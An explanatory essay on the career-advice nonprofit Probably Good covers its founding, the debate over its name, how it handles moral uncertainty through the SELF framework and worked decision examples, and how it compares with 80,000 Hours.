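# Probably Good's approach to choosing a career under uncertainty

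## What is Probably Good, and what does its name mean?

Probably Good is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to help the world. The brothers Omer and Sella Nevo announced it in November 2020. *Probably Good Foundation Inc*, an entry in Impala's database of nonprofits, lists services including a career guide, career profiles, overviews of global problems, one-to-one advising and a job board, and records that the organization is tax-exempt in the United States. Readers began to disagree about what the "Probably" referred to as soon as they saw the name.

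### Effective altruism and two kinds of uncertainty

The organisation came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways to help others most. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) treats EA as a question and a set of principles for approaching it, broader than any one answer. One of those principles is scope sensitivity, the idea that saving a thousand lives matters a lot more than saving ten. For someone choosing a job, this means considering how much each job helps people compared with the others on offer, as well as whether it helps.

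Much of that comparison depends on the cause area, the broad problem that a career addresses, such as global health, animal welfare or risks from AI. *A framework for comparing global problems* suggests that the choice of problem may affect a career's social impact more than anything else. Some people in the movement accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, and so favour work on dangers that could end or cripple civilisation. 80,000 Hours, the movement's best-known career adviser, emphasises longtermism and risks from AI more than Probably Good does, by Probably Good's account.

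Anyone who tries to rank careers this way faces two kinds of uncertainty. Empirical uncertainty means not knowing the facts, and better data can reduce it. For example, an economics graduate considering a job at a development charity doesn't know whether the charity's programme raises incomes, or whether the next applicant would do the job just as well. Moral uncertainty means not knowing which values are right. Suppose the graduate learned that one job would spare a million hens from cages and another would save ten children from malaria. More data wouldn't settle the choice, because it depends on how much a hen's suffering matters compared with a child's life.

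### From local advice to an international service

Omer and Sella Nevo both helped to found EA Israel. They gave career advice there for several years while Omer ran a startup and Sella led Google's flood forecasting project. They came to think the effective altruism movement needed a more generalist adviser alongside 80,000 Hours, and they consulted 80,000 Hours before setting up Probably Good. EA Forum's *Probably Good*, an encyclopedia entry on the movement's main discussion site, dates their public announcement to 6 November 2020.

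Probably Good launched its first website on 1 March 2021. The site contained the start of a career guide and two career profiles, one on founding nonprofits and one on development economics. Probably Good introduced it as a minimal viable product that was "not even viable yet". A later beta version had more than twice the content, but Probably Good still thought that the vast majority of people should encounter 80,000 Hours first. By July 2022 the organisation had received $300,000 from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of EA projects now called Coefficient Giving.

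On 16 May 2023 Probably Good opened applications for one-to-one advising and launched a redesigned site and a finished guide. It also introduced Itamar Shatz, a writer on applied psychology and philosophy with a Cambridge doctorate, as its head of growth. When it advertised for a chief executive in April 2024, it described its work as "bottlenecked by management capacity".

At the end of 2024, Probably Good received a substantial new grant from Open Philanthropy and appointed a new executive director, Shatz. Its job advertisement from that December, *Groups and/or Advising Lead*, mentions both changes. The founders, who had run the organisation from the start, moved to a newly established board. Under Shatz, Probably Good stopped its advising programme and rebuilt it almost from scratch. It announced the relaunch in April 2025 and has grown quickly since.

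### The three founding principles

The announcement of 2020 set out three principles.

The first principle on the list is optimising for impact, which covers both how the organisation is run and the guidance it gives. The founders wrote that Probably Good should never be content with "just doing good", and should keep using evidence and careful analysis to find out how it, and the careers it recommends, can do as much good as possible. This makes it hard to read the name as a plea to settle for any job that does some good, because the principle requires an adviser to go on and ask whether another job would do more.

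Agnosticism is the principle of advising people with different moral and factual views, and of stating which assumptions make a path promising. But the founders did not intend to be agnostic where the empirical evidence is well established, or where the relevant profession or academic field has reached a consensus.

The experimental approach commits the organisation to criticising its own strategies ruthlessly, admitting when they have failed, changing course, and measuring its impact carefully and openly. Scrapping the advising programme after the change of director fits this principle well.

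Optimising and agnosticism conflict to some extent, because an adviser has to say what should be maximised, and an agnostic adviser declines to decide that for everyone. The founders therefore aimed to help each person maximise the impact of their career given their own values, circumstances and motivations. They did not consider the problem solved, and the first item on their list of open questions was how to define a consistent agnostic worldview and keep to it.

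### The argument over the name

Commenters on Probably Good's announcement argued at length about its name. One of them, Michael, started the discussion by asking how committed the founders were to it. He wrote that the name did not show that the organisation dealt in careers, since advice on donations or on a present for a friend could be probably good too. His more serious objection was that it made him think of someone settling for a decent answer instead of pushing towards the best one, though he did not think this described the founders. He worried most that newcomers used to confident marketing might discount every claim they hear, taking "certainly" to mean "probably" and "probably" to mean "maybe".

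Other commenters were harsher. One reasoned that if "Probably Good" described the advice, the advice might be low-effort, and if it described the careers, they must have a significant chance of doing harm. Another said they would be embarrassed to refer anyone to an organisation with a jokey name. This commenter had also misread the post's original title, "A New Career Guidance Organization: Probably Good", as a judgement on whether the world needed such an organisation, and the founders changed the title.

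Omer Nevo replied that he meant "good" in both senses, the quality of the advice and its moral results, and that the organisation was uncertain about both. "Probably" was there to warn people of that uncertainty. He largely agreed with Michael that the name makes people less likely to expect certainty but more likely to dismiss the work as poor. He preferred to risk looking modest, because people who trust advice too much may follow it with too little thought, which can do real harm. He also argued that an organisation has other ways to show that its work is good, but very few ways to make people less sure of it.

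Michael asked what supported that last claim. Nevo offered two pieces of evidence, neither of which he called strong. First, 80,000 Hours had told its readers clearly and repeatedly how uncertain its advice was, but this hadn't had the effect it wanted. Second, Nevo set expectations in the first few minutes of his own consultations because, when he hadn't, he had found them very hard to correct half an hour later.

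As Michael pointed out, the example of 80,000 Hours is a problem for Nevo's case. If plain, repeated warnings fail, a name may well fail too. And if the rest of the site is full of caveats, most readers will understand the warning without help from the name, while a few will treat any list of careers as definitive no matter who publishes it. Nevo's remark about timing is a partial answer, since people see a name before any caveat. But this is a reason to put the warning early, and he granted that a tagline might do that as well as a name. By the end he agreed that the choice probably mattered little.

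Neither side had much data. The founders had already tested the name on a number of people, including some unfamiliar with EA, and had sometimes hidden that the project was theirs. Michael's objections came up, but rarely, and the name did better than the alternatives. Nevo acknowledged that the answers might still have been kinder than people's real opinions. Michael's comment had received 75 upvotes, which another commenter took as strong evidence that many forum readers found the name off-putting. The upvotes seem weaker evidence than that, because people upvote comments for being well argued as well as for being right, and regular forum readers were only part of the audience the founders hoped to reach.

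The founders' own main worry was the name's light tone. They kept it because the people they asked found it more interesting than a descriptive name, and because they expected their writing to be serious enough to offset the tone. Some readers liked the name. One recalled that the Danish brewer Carlsberg had done very well by calling its beer probably the best in the world. Another took the name as a promise to moderately increase the impact of many readers, whereas 80,000 Hours aimed to greatly increase the impact of fewer.

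Remi T read the name most literally, at first taking it to promise something like a 70% chance of a career with a good impact. Remi T put the odds of doing some good without the movement's help at more than 95%, and so suggested "Probably better" instead. Nevo thought people would ask "better than what?" and did not want to lose the moral sense of "good".

Remi T had noticed that a career that will probably do some good is easy to find and is not what an optimiser looks for, but the exchange then passed over this point. Optimisers in this movement usually compare expected value, the average of an option's possible results, each weighted by its probability. Suppose one job is certain to help 10 people, and a research post has a one in ten chance of helping 1,000. The research post has an expected value of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 people helped, ten times that of the safe job, but it will probably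 help nobody. Somebody who wanted a career that was "probably good" in the plain sense would turn it down. The founders would not reject it on that ground. In the same comment thread, they treated the "hits-based" approach, which accepts a low chance of success in return for a much higher average, as one of several reasonable views on which their organisation should stay agnostic.

### Three claims in two words

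Some of the disagreement arose because the name can suggest several different claims, and people sometimes objected to one that the founders weren't making.

Nevo wanted the name to convey that the advice may be wrong. It doesn't refer to how hard anyone should try. A doctor, for example, can call a diagnosis probably right and still be looking for the right one.

The founders also held that no single path is best for everyone. They argued for this in their founding documents, but did not at first use it to defend the name. In its founding paper on impact, Probably Good cited moral uncertainty as a reason to support work in several cause areas, and pointed to people who would find it difficult to enter many of the paths that advisers then recommended. By 2023 Nevo was linking this view to the name. Asked how the organisation differed from 80,000 Hours, he replied that it was a lot more uncertain,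 "as indicated by the name", and that this affected which careers it was open to. This view is also compatible with optimising, because each person can still have a best path to look for even if it differs from other people's.

The remaining claim is that a good-enough career suffices. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in the 1950s for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. A satisficer sets a standard, considers options as they turn up and takes the first that meets it. A person who stops early because they would lose more than they are likely to gain from another month of research is still optimising, not satisficing, because they want the best result after accounting for the search itself. The founders never claimed that a good-enough career suffices, and this claim contradicts their principle of optimising for impact.

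Some of their plans still look like satisficing. The paper on impact proposes easier options for people who are not yet willing to move abroad, or who are attached to a cause such as climate change and won't weigh it against others. The founders gave an optimiser's reason for this. They expected an easier change now to lead some of these people to consider higher-impact changes later, and a larger audience to make up for including some less impactful careers. Either expectation could be wrong, and they said they intended to measure whether more people ended up on the top paths as a result.

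The organisation's short statement of its purpose has changed since 2020, when it wanted to help people "do as much good as possible". *We grew ~10x last year, and are now planning for the next 10x* (Probably Good, 2026) gives the goal as helping people to build careers that are good for them and for the world, and the organisation's current forum profile has nearly the same wording. The new statement drops "as much as possible" and adds the worker's own good as a second aim, without specifying how much of either is enough. The same post still includes the aim of getting the right people working on the right solutions to the right problems. But a newcomer who sees only the name and the slogan could fairly conclude that a decent career is enough, which a sentence in the 2020 announcement rules out.

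## How does uncertainty change the advice?

Probably Good says it focuses on information and decision-making tools more than on final answers because of the weight it puts on uncertainty. An adviser who doubts their own conclusions can still teach people how to make their own decisions.

The founders also had a practical reason. In the discussion after Probably Good's announcement, they wrote that EA groups were investing more and more in the careers of people in a very few countries, while people elsewhere had little guidance. Someone in Nairobi has little use for a list of the best jobs in London, but might benefit from a method for finding such jobs. Probably Good's *An introductory guide to policy careers* (2025) still follows this approach, explaining how geography and nationality affect which areas of policy are most promising and how readers can test whether the work suits them.

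### Working through the career guide

Probably Good sets out its method mainly in a three-part career guide. *Career guide*, an entry on BetterEvaluation, a website of resources for evaluators, lists the parts' titles as questions: what does it mean to make an impact, what does an impactful career look like, and how can you apply this to your life? Suppose that Dana, an economics graduate with an offer from a development charity, works through them in order.

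Dana starts with her values. The founders wanted readers to think about who deserves moral concern, including people far away, animals and people in the distant future. Dana decides that a stranger abroad matters as much as a neighbour, but she can't decide how much future generations matter. She can leave that question open and still compare global problems, as long as she remembers that some of her comparisons depend on the answer.

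In the second part she assesses particular roles and considers their career capital, meaning the skills, experience and connections that would give her better opportunities later. Career capital is especially useful to someone as unsure as Dana. She could use the skill of running a good field trial in either global health or animal welfare, so it would keep much of its value if she changed her mind about which matters more.

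The third part covers finding opportunities, setting goals and reducing the remaining uncertainties before taking a next step. It makes sense to run the quickest tests first. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* lists tests from shortest to longest: two to five hours of reading about a field, two to twenty hours of talking to people in it, a project of one to four weeks, and only then an internship or graduate study lasting two months to two years. If Dana learns from three conversations that the charity's economists spend most of their time on grant reports, she can lower her estimate of how well she would do there and return to the second part after only a few evenings.

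### The SELF framework

Probably Good assesses roles using the SELF framework, which considers the significance of the problem, the efficacy of the method, the leverage of the role and personal fit. When it published the first two chapters on SELF in July 2022, Probably Good wrote that the framework was "by no means reinventing the wheel" and acknowledged its debt to 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours' *What does a fulfilling, high-impact career look like for you?* lists four ways to have more impact that closely match SELF's factors: a more pressing problem, a better intervention, more leverage, and a job that fits better.

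Problem significance is how much it would matter to make progress on the problem. Most of Dana's moral uncertainty is about significance, because it depends on whose welfare counts and by how much. Method efficacy is how well a given approach works on that problem. If the charity's training courses don't raise incomes, they won't reduce poverty, however large the problem is. Trials can often measure efficacy, at least for programmes whose results show up within a few years.

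Role leverage is how much influence a person has in that position. An official who allocates a health budget usually has more leverage than an analyst who checks the figures. Personal fit is how well Dana would do in the role. 80,000 Hours defines it as a person's chance of succeeding compared with the average. Dana should also ask whether she would enjoy the work enough to stay.

All of these estimates also depend on what would happen if Dana didn't take the charity job. Probably Good's *Counterfactual Impact* (2023) gives the example of a doctor who directly saves many lives but makes a smaller difference than that count suggests, because other doctors would have treated some of the patients. Dana should likewise ask how good the charity's second-choice candidate is, and what she would give up by turning down her own next-best offer.

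The announcement of the framework lists the four factors but gives no formula for combining them. Multiplying them is the natural choice because each one scales the others. For example, a powerful position achieves nothing in a programme that has no effect. But multiplication compounds errors. If each of Dana's four estimates may be wrong by a factor of 2, their product may be wrong by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16.

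A factor of 16 is the extreme case. If each of the four estimates is independently either double the truth or half of it, with equal chances, the errors cancel three times in eight, make the product wrong by a factor of 4 half the time, and make it wrong by a factor of 16 one time in eight. But assuming independence is optimistic, because someone who is enthusiastic about a charity will tend to overrate the problem, the programme, the post and their own suitability together.

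Comparing two jobs involves eight estimates, so in the worst case the ratio between them is wrong by a factor of 256. If both jobs are in the same programme, any error about the problem or the method affects them equally and cancels out, which leaves four estimates and a worst case of 16. SELF is therefore a much better guide to choosing between jobs within a field than to choosing a field, which is also where moral uncertainty causes the most error.

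### Agnosticism in practice

The founders' agnosticism is meant for that second kind of choice. A commenter called Jack asked whether Probably Good would simply help somebody who said they wanted a career in global health, or first check that they knew why some people in EA rank other causes higher.

Sella Nevo replied that it would depend on the person. Someone with no cause in mind would get material on comparing causes. Someone set on a cause that was hard to reconcile with EA would get more of the arguments, but wouldn't have to accept or even read them to get help. For people choosing among causes that people in EA take seriously, he gave the example of a career profile on development economics. The profile would list as a disadvantage that the path is promising mainly on a near-term view and unclear on a long-term one, and would link to material on the question.

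Conditional advice can be correct whichever view is right. According to the profile, development economics looks good if Dana mainly cares about people alive now, and she decides whether that condition applies to her. But many readers will never consider the condition, and an agnostic adviser can do little to make them examine it beyond mentioning it. Nevo acknowledged that someone who skipped the guide and went straight to a global health page would mostly read about global health, not about whether to choose it.

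The founders' agnosticism doesn't extend to claims that contradict settled evidence or expert consensus, so a reader who believes that bed nets don't prevent malaria shouldn't expect a profile built around that belief. Omer Nevo added that he would not be accepting of people who reached their conclusions in "shoddy ways". The founders started by including any cause that a non-negligible share of people in EA found promising, which potentially covered psychedelics, anti-ageing research and macroeconomic policy. This criterion made their agnosticism depend on the views of one movement's members, and they expected to replace it with something better.

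Another commenter, Manuel, who had helped some 30 people plan their careers, thought that an adviser who tried to cover every cause in every country might end up giving bad advice. The founders agreed that this was a real danger. Part of their answer was to require interviews with at least seven experts in a field before giving high-confidence advice in the profiles they were then writing. An article marked as low-confidence would still require at least three interviews and would carry a warning to readers.

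The rule guards reasonably well against amateur mistakes about what a job involves or how people get into it. It is less useful for comparing fields. Seven development economists have all chosen development economics, probably for similar reasons. Dana also can't work out how much future people matter by doing more interviews.

### Choosing between two worldviews

Suppose she has narrowed her options to three paths and scores each under two worldviews, one concerned mainly with people alive now and the other with the long-term future. The scores are invented. Let *p* be the probability she gives to the long-term worldview. A path's regret under a worldview is how far its score falls below the best path's score.

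| Path | Near-term score | Long-term score | Expected value | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: development economics | 10 | 1 | 10 − 9*p* | 9 |
| B: research on civilisation-ending pandemics | 1 | 10 | 1 + 9*p* | 9 |
| C: epidemic preparedness in poor countries | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

C has the highest expected value only when Dana is almost evenly split between the two worldviews, although it looks like the obvious choice for anyone who is unsure. It beats A only if 10 − 9*p* is less than 6, which means *p* is above 4/9, and it beats B only if 1 + 9*p* is less than 6, which means *p* is below 5/9. If she thinks the long-term worldview has a 30% chance of being right, A has an expected value of 7.3 and she should take it, even though there is a fair chance she will have spent her career on the wrong thing.

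The compromise, C, wins over a wider range of *p* when it scores higher. If it scored 8 under both worldviews, it would win for any *p* between 2/9 and 7/9. If it scored 5.5 or less under both, it would never win outright.

A person who wants to minimize their largest regret will choose C whatever the value of *p*, because C's largest regret is 4 and each other option's is 9. Under this rule, Dana would choose C even if she were 99% sure of the near-term worldview, and would give up almost four points of expected value.

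All of this assumes that a point means the same thing under both worldviews, and philosophers dispute whether any such common scale exists. The choice of scale can change the advice. Suppose that someone who accepts the long-term worldview thinks much more is at stake, so that every score in that column should be ten times larger. A now scores 10 and 10, B scores 1 and 100, and C scores 6 and 60. The ranking of the paths under each worldview is the same as before, but both arguments for the compromise, C, no longer hold. B now has the highest expected value whenever *p* is above 1/9, and it also has the smallest worst-case regret, at 9 compared with 40 for C and 90 for A.

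An agnostic adviser can avoid this difficulty by giving Dana the two columns without adding them up, but Dana can't avoid it as easily because she has to take one job.

Whichever scale she uses, the calculation still gives her a best option, or occasionally a tie. Uncertainty changed which path was best in the example, but it gave her no reason to settle for a worse one. With the original scores and *p* at one half, A and B are each worth 5.5 and C is worth 6. A satisficer might set the standard at 5 and take A because it came up first, which gives up half a point without any benefit unless there is another reason to stop looking.

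### Could anything justify settling for good enough?

The most obvious further reason is the time that searching takes. The first two rungs of 80,000 Hours' ladder take at most 25 hours, but the last can take two years, and nobody can do that for every career. A maximiser will reply that the calculation should include the effort of searching. In the original example, with *p* at one half, learning for certain which worldview was right would let Dana choose a path worth 10 instead of one worth 6, so it would be worth up to four points of effort. With *p* at 0.1, it would be worth only 0.9 points, because she would probably have chosen A anyway.

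This reply is right but incomplete, because working out when to stop also takes time and guesswork, and at some point Dana has to follow a rule she hasn't calculated. 80,000 Hours suggests stopping when the answers no longer change or the time budget runs out. A maximiser can accept a rule like that as the procedure that gives the best results on average.

Caution about worst cases supports settling less than it seems to. A cautious person who follows the rule of smallest regret is still looking for the best option, just by a different measure, and that rule selects C as firmly as expected value selects A or B. A maximiser will also question whether caution is appropriate here. It makes sense to be careful with one's own income, since losing half of it hurts more than gaining half again would help. But that reasoning doesn't apply to saving people from malaria, because the hundredth person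 Dana saves has as much to lose as the first.

Caution is more convincing as a way to rule out options. 80,000 Hours' *Summary* of its career advice tells readers to eliminate options that carry unacceptable personal risks, might do significant harm or would compromise their character, even if those options could do a lot of good overall. Dana can then choose the remaining option that she expects to do the most good.

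A better argument is that people have reason to distrust their own estimates, because the option that looks best is likely to be one they have overrated. If ten jobs are all worth 6, and Dana's estimate of each is equally likely to be 2 points too high or too low, the chance that at least one looks like an 8 is over 99.9%, and she will pick one that does. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

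A maximiser can adjust for uncertainty by moving each estimate towards the average for similar jobs, and moving it further where the evidence is weaker. Suppose the average is 6. A speculative job that looks like a 12, on evidence that deserves half weight, drops to 9. A well-understood job that looks like a 10, on evidence that deserves nine-tenths weight, drops only to 9.6 and is now the better choice. The maximiser can still rank the jobs, but the order has changed. The gap between them has also shrunk from 2 points to 0.6, so weeks of further research are less worthwhile. Together with the time and effort of searching, this is the strongest reason uncertainty gives for stopping early, and it is consistent with maximising.

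Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, raised a different worry in a 2022 essay, *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*. He argued that people who maximise one thing tend to sacrifice everything else for it, which is a terrible idea unless they are very sure they have chosen the right thing. But people in effective altruism (EA) are trying to maximise something that they disagree about and can't reliably define or measure. Karnofsky thought the movement needed constant moderation and pluralism to stay safe.

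A maximiser can correctly reply that honesty, friendships and other people's trust are part of the good, or at least protect it, so someone who disregards them is maximising badly. But Karnofsky's point was that maximisers may not notice what they have left out, and better estimates of the things they did include won't fix that. His warning is mainly a reason for Dana not to go too far for her goal, for example by misleading a donor or giving up everything outside work. It gives her much less reason to take the weaker of two honest jobs.

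There is also a case for "good enough" that doesn't depend on uncertainty. In *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, Cholbi accepts that people have a moral responsibility to choose their work wisely, because it affects others, but denies that they must do what is best for others. On this view, they should look for a job that lets them do their fair share and become the kind of person they want to become. Dana could accept this even if she were certain of every score in the table. A maximiser will object that doing her fair share doesn't help the people she could have helped by doing more, particularly when so many others don't do their share. More research into careers won't resolve this disagreement, because it is about how much she is morally required to do.

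## How does the approach differ from that of 80,000 Hours?

80,000 Hours and Probably Good ask readers many of the same questions, but 80,000 Hours answers more of them itself. It ranks world problems, lists the careers it thinks do most to solve them, and leaves readers to work out which of those careers they could do well.

### From world problems to a job

In its more advanced series of articles, 80,000 Hours first considers which problems are most pressing, then which careers contribute most to solving them, which of those careers suit the reader, and how to plan and explore. It judges a problem by its scale, how neglected it is, and how much progress extra work would make.

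80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* explains how this reasoning led from global poverty to AI. The world's poorest people are about 20 times poorer than someone on the US poverty line, so money should go about 20 times as far in helping them. Choosing the best health programmes might multiply the benefit by another five, making it 100 times as large. The founders then looked for even bigger or more neglected problems, moving on to factory farming, then to future generations, who can't vote or buy anything, and then to the dangers most likely to end civilisation. Risks from AI have topped the ranking since 2016.

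80,000 Hours' *Which careers help the most people?* covers five ways a reader can contribute after choosing a problem: research, government and policy, communicating ideas, building organisations, and earning to give, which means taking a better-paid job to donate much of the extra salary. 80,000 Hours regards earning to give as a baseline that most of its readers can beat.

80,000 Hours considers personal fit late in its process, but fit can overturn the earlier conclusions. It thinks a person may well have 100 times the impact in an opportunity that fits them better, which matches the gain it claims for switching from work on poverty in rich countries to global health. By these estimates, someone who would be a mediocre AI researcher but an excellent malaria researcher could do more good by working on malaria.

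Probably Good's SELF framework uses nearly the same factors as 80,000 Hours, so they mainly disagree about who should estimate how much each problem matters. 80,000 Hours makes these estimates for its readers, while Probably Good tries to help readers make their own.

### The turn towards AI

In March 2025, Niel Bowerman, the chief executive of 80,000 Hours, announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that the organisation would concentrate on helping the world prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80,000 Hours, 2025) gives three reasons: AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, there is still time to influence it before laws and norms are in place, and 80,000 Hours thought it could help more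 people to use that time. 80,000 Hours called the change a bet that might not pay off, and still didn't think that everyone trying to maximise their impact should work on AI.

People interested in other causes lost out, because 80,000 Hours said it would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI. It kept its older articles online and continued to list other jobs, though more selectively. It expected these areas to become more neglected as a result, and said it was glad that organisations such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers already worked on them. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) describes a related change that June, when the organisation replaced separate categories of problem with a more unified ranking.

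One critic on the EA Forum took the new strategy to mean that 80,000 Hours thought the search for the best way to do good was over. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours replied that people and organisations have always had to pick an intermediate goal. That is true, but the change is still a loss for readers who relied on 80,000 Hours to compare causes. The organisation now warns them that its views on problems unrelated to AI probably won't stay current, because they rest mainly on past research.

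When 80,000 Hours announced the bet, it called AGI by 2030 plausible. In 2026 it changed the underlying forecast to "within the next decade", and it now considers AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gives neither period a probability above 50%.

80,000 Hours has kept its focus on AI while reaching out to more kinds of people. Its *Half-year update* announced a new edition of its career guide for May 2026, with two added chapters on AI. The guide's author, co-founder Benjamin Todd, told Qureshi that month that AI could take over AI research and development within a few years, but his book is still a general career guide. Its subtitle, *How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*, is close to Probably Good's statement of its purpose. In November, Rob Wiblin's *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026) suggested projects that people who can't switch to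 working on AI full time could help with.

### The people 80,000 Hours left to others

80,000 Hours had a narrow audience well before 2025. In *What will 80,000 Hours provide (and not provide)*, Benjamin Todd (2020) wrote that at least half of its effort went to English speakers aged 20 to 35 with perhaps a 5% or better chance of succeeding in one of its priority paths, the careers it ranked highest. About 30% went to other ways of tackling its priority problems and 20% to everything else.

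He acknowledged that this left out, among others, people who wanted to work on global health or factory farming, people outside the US and UK, most people over 35, and people who could make a useful change but not into a priority path. 80,000 Hours could also speak to only about a fifth of those who applied for one-to-one advice, because advising each person took three to four hours.

Todd hoped that other groups would fill these gaps. The Nevo brothers consulted 80,000 Hours after it published a post about such gaps. They wanted Probably Good to help people across most of the range Todd had described, including those whose values led them to different causes.

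### How the two compare now

When a reader asked Probably Good in 2023 how it differed from 80,000 Hours, it mentioned its work on global health and development, its greater uncertainty, and an audience more varied in worldview, country and educational background. It added that it wasn't trying to be different. It thought careers advice was a big enough field for several teams, and it mainly wanted to do more.

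Another reader, Jamie, asked how Probably Good differed in substance from 80,000 Hours. Probably Good replied that the two organisations had the same goal and differed mostly in emphasis and approach. It gave relatively more weight to moral uncertainty and to worldview diversification, which means spreading effort across several views of what matters instead of relying on one, and it therefore preferred offering tools to offering conclusions.

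In May 2026, Probably Good said in the comments on its *We grew ~10x last year* (2026) that the main difference was breadth. It said it covered more causes, more kinds of people and more services, and aimed to list a wider range of jobs. It didn't mention uncertainty this time. The change of emphasis makes sense, because by then 80,000 Hours had stopped investigating most of the causes that Probably Good covers, and readers could see that difference without knowing how confident either organisation was.

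80,000 Hours advises more people than Probably Good, despite its narrower focus. The Career Advising Meta Forum's *EA Career Advising Ecosystem Mapping*, which advisers drew up at a London conference in 2025, lists about 1,400 to 1,600 advisees a year for 80,000 Hours and about 500 for Probably Good, noting that the latter figure is uncertain and growing. Its compilers didn't mean the list to be authoritative. Both organisations typically offer one call, which Probably Good supplements with follow-ups.

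### 80,000 Hours is uncertain too

80,000 Hours and Probably Good differ in how confident they are, but only by degree. 80,000 Hours writes that it is "far from confident" in the exact order of its problem list and pretty sure that some of it is wrong. It also gives conditional advice, much as an agnostic adviser would. It says that a reader who rejects its views on AGI, catastrophic risks, future generations and speculative work should move factory farming and global health up the list. If that reader also thinks that animals don't matter morally, global health might come first. But someone who cares only about people alive today and expects AGI as early as 2030 could plausibly still put AI and pandemics at the top.

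80,000 Hours also warns readers against narrowing their options too early. If careers differ enormously in impact, a person who stops looking too soon may miss one that is far better.

80,000 Hours even teaches moral uncertainty. Its *Moral uncertainty* gives the example of a diner choosing between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto who would enjoy both equally. The diner suspects that animal welfare doesn't matter morally, but sees a 45% chance that it does, in which case eating the foie gras would be deeply wrong. A diner who acted only on the more likely view would treat the dishes as equally good. 80,000 Hours thinks the risotto is clearly the better choice, because the diner loses nothing by choosing it if animal welfare doesn't matter and avoids a serious wrong if it does.

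80,000 Hours concludes that moral uncertainty strengthens the case for longtermism. It argues that even people who doubt that creating more happy lives makes the world better should give that view some weight, and that the future could contain so many lives that some weight is enough to support longtermism. Probably Good draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that an uncertain adviser should support several causes.

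The restaurant is an easier case than a career because the diner gives up nothing by choosing the risotto, whereas an economist who moves from malaria to work on the long-term future gives up benefits to people alive now. Whether the move is worthwhile depends on how to compare the stakes under different moral views. 80,000 Hours' argument depends on a scale like the one that multiplied Dana's long-term scores by ten. Someone who doubts that moral views share a scale can be just as uncertain as 80,000 Hours without becoming a longtermist.

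Many readers seem to miss these doubts. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous contributors answer* (2020) includes a complaint that people take its advice "as gospel" because it largely dominated careers advice for people in EA. The format may be part of the problem, since a ranking is easy to remember and pass on, while the reasons for doubting it are in the answers to questions further down the page.

When Probably Good announced its beta website, it called 80,000 Hours unparalleled in comprehensiveness, quality and effectiveness. It suggested introducing people to Probably Good first only if there was a specific reason, such as an aversion to longtermism. It didn't present itself as a way to correct overconfidence.

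### Should an adviser be broad or narrow?

Manuel warned the founders that covering every cause and country might lead to bad advice, and he wanted them to start narrow. He argued that high-impact careers are complex, hard to evaluate and often changing, so an adviser should master one cause, country or field before expanding. He pointed out that 80,000 Hours had narrowed its scope, partly to the countries it knew best.

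Probably Good replied that its founders had already started small, with several years of coaching in Israel. They planned to rely on interviews with experts and also to tell people what to investigate in their own country or profession. They preferred giving preliminary guidance to many people over giving a complete analysis to a few.

In 2020, Todd had heard the opposite complaint from a community organiser, weeatquince, who said 80,000 Hours' focus on the long-term future was driving people away from EA. One person, weeatquince told him, had pretended to be "super interested in AI" to get coaching. The organiser thought an organisation could hold views on causes and still advise impartially, as civil servants do for ministers whose politics they don't share.

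Todd accepted that 80,000 Hours should pay more attention to its effect on the community, but not that it should cover more causes. He thought that leaving out the ranking would remove one of the most informative parts of its advice, and that promoting causes its staff didn't consider top priorities would mislead people about what they believed. He also had only about 14 staff for six priority areas, and they already struggled to keep the advice up to date. He preferred advice on each cause, such as global poverty or animals, to come from people who prioritised it. This argument favours several specialists, so a generalist like Probably Good only partly fits it.

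A more sympathetic commenter, Pablo, described Probably Good's approach as "relative optimization" in a much larger space. He contrasted this with absolute optimisation within the small group of people who have a chance of entering 80,000 Hours' highest-impact paths.

Whether a broad adviser does as much good as a narrow one depends on how much causes differ in value and on whether its advice moves people between them. 80,000 Hours thinks that work on the most pressing problems can be worth between 100 and 1,000 times as much as work in a familiar cause, such as education in a rich country. As an illustration, if a career in education is worth 1, one in global health 100 and one in AI 1,000, then moving someone from education to AI adds 999 and moving them to global health adds 99. A broad adviser would have to move about ten people into global health to match each person a narrow adviser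 moves into AI. If AI is worth only 300, about three people are enough. But if the broad adviser only helps teachers do twice as much good while they stay in teaching, each adds 1, and it would take hundreds of them to match one person moved into AI.

Covering many causes is therefore easiest to defend when it moves people into much better work and those people would never have gone into AI. The founders thought there were many such people, because education and experience tie people to a field as much as their values do. Todd said that the size of the differences between causes was probably the main reason for 80,000 Hours' view, and neither organisation could measure it reliably.

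Manuel's worry about quality remains. Interviews and decision tools improve written advice, but in a live call an adviser still has to answer questions about a field they may hardly know. In their announcement, the founders mentioned that Probably Good could act as a "router", helping people with their first decisions and then connecting them to specialists. This is probably the best response, because an adviser can do it without knowing every field in depth. It has also become easier since 2020, because there are more specialists. The 2025 mapping includes separate services for doctors, business consultants, animal advocates and experienced professionals moving into AI safety.

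### Where each would send two people

If Tomas, a programmer with 12 years' experience, decided to work on AI safety, Probably Good would most likely send him to 80,000 Hours. In its answer to Jamie, Probably Good said that people who strongly endorse longtermism, and even more so those who endorse 80,000 Hours' top priority paths, would mostly find that 80,000 Hours already met their needs. Probably Good supported these causes too, but tended to direct people to 80,000 Hours because it had specialised in them.

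80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* links to reviews of nine AI-focused career paths, including technical research, security, policy and grantmaking. Tomas would still have to find out which he could do well. He might also try Successif, which advises experienced professionals on AI safety careers and offers several sessions throughout a career change.

Dana, the economics graduate, is still undecided between global health, animal welfare and the long-term future. In 2026, Probably Good described advising people like her, who want a broad perspective across causes, and then perhaps referring them to a specialist. If she settled on animal welfare, that specialist could be Animal Advocacy Careers.

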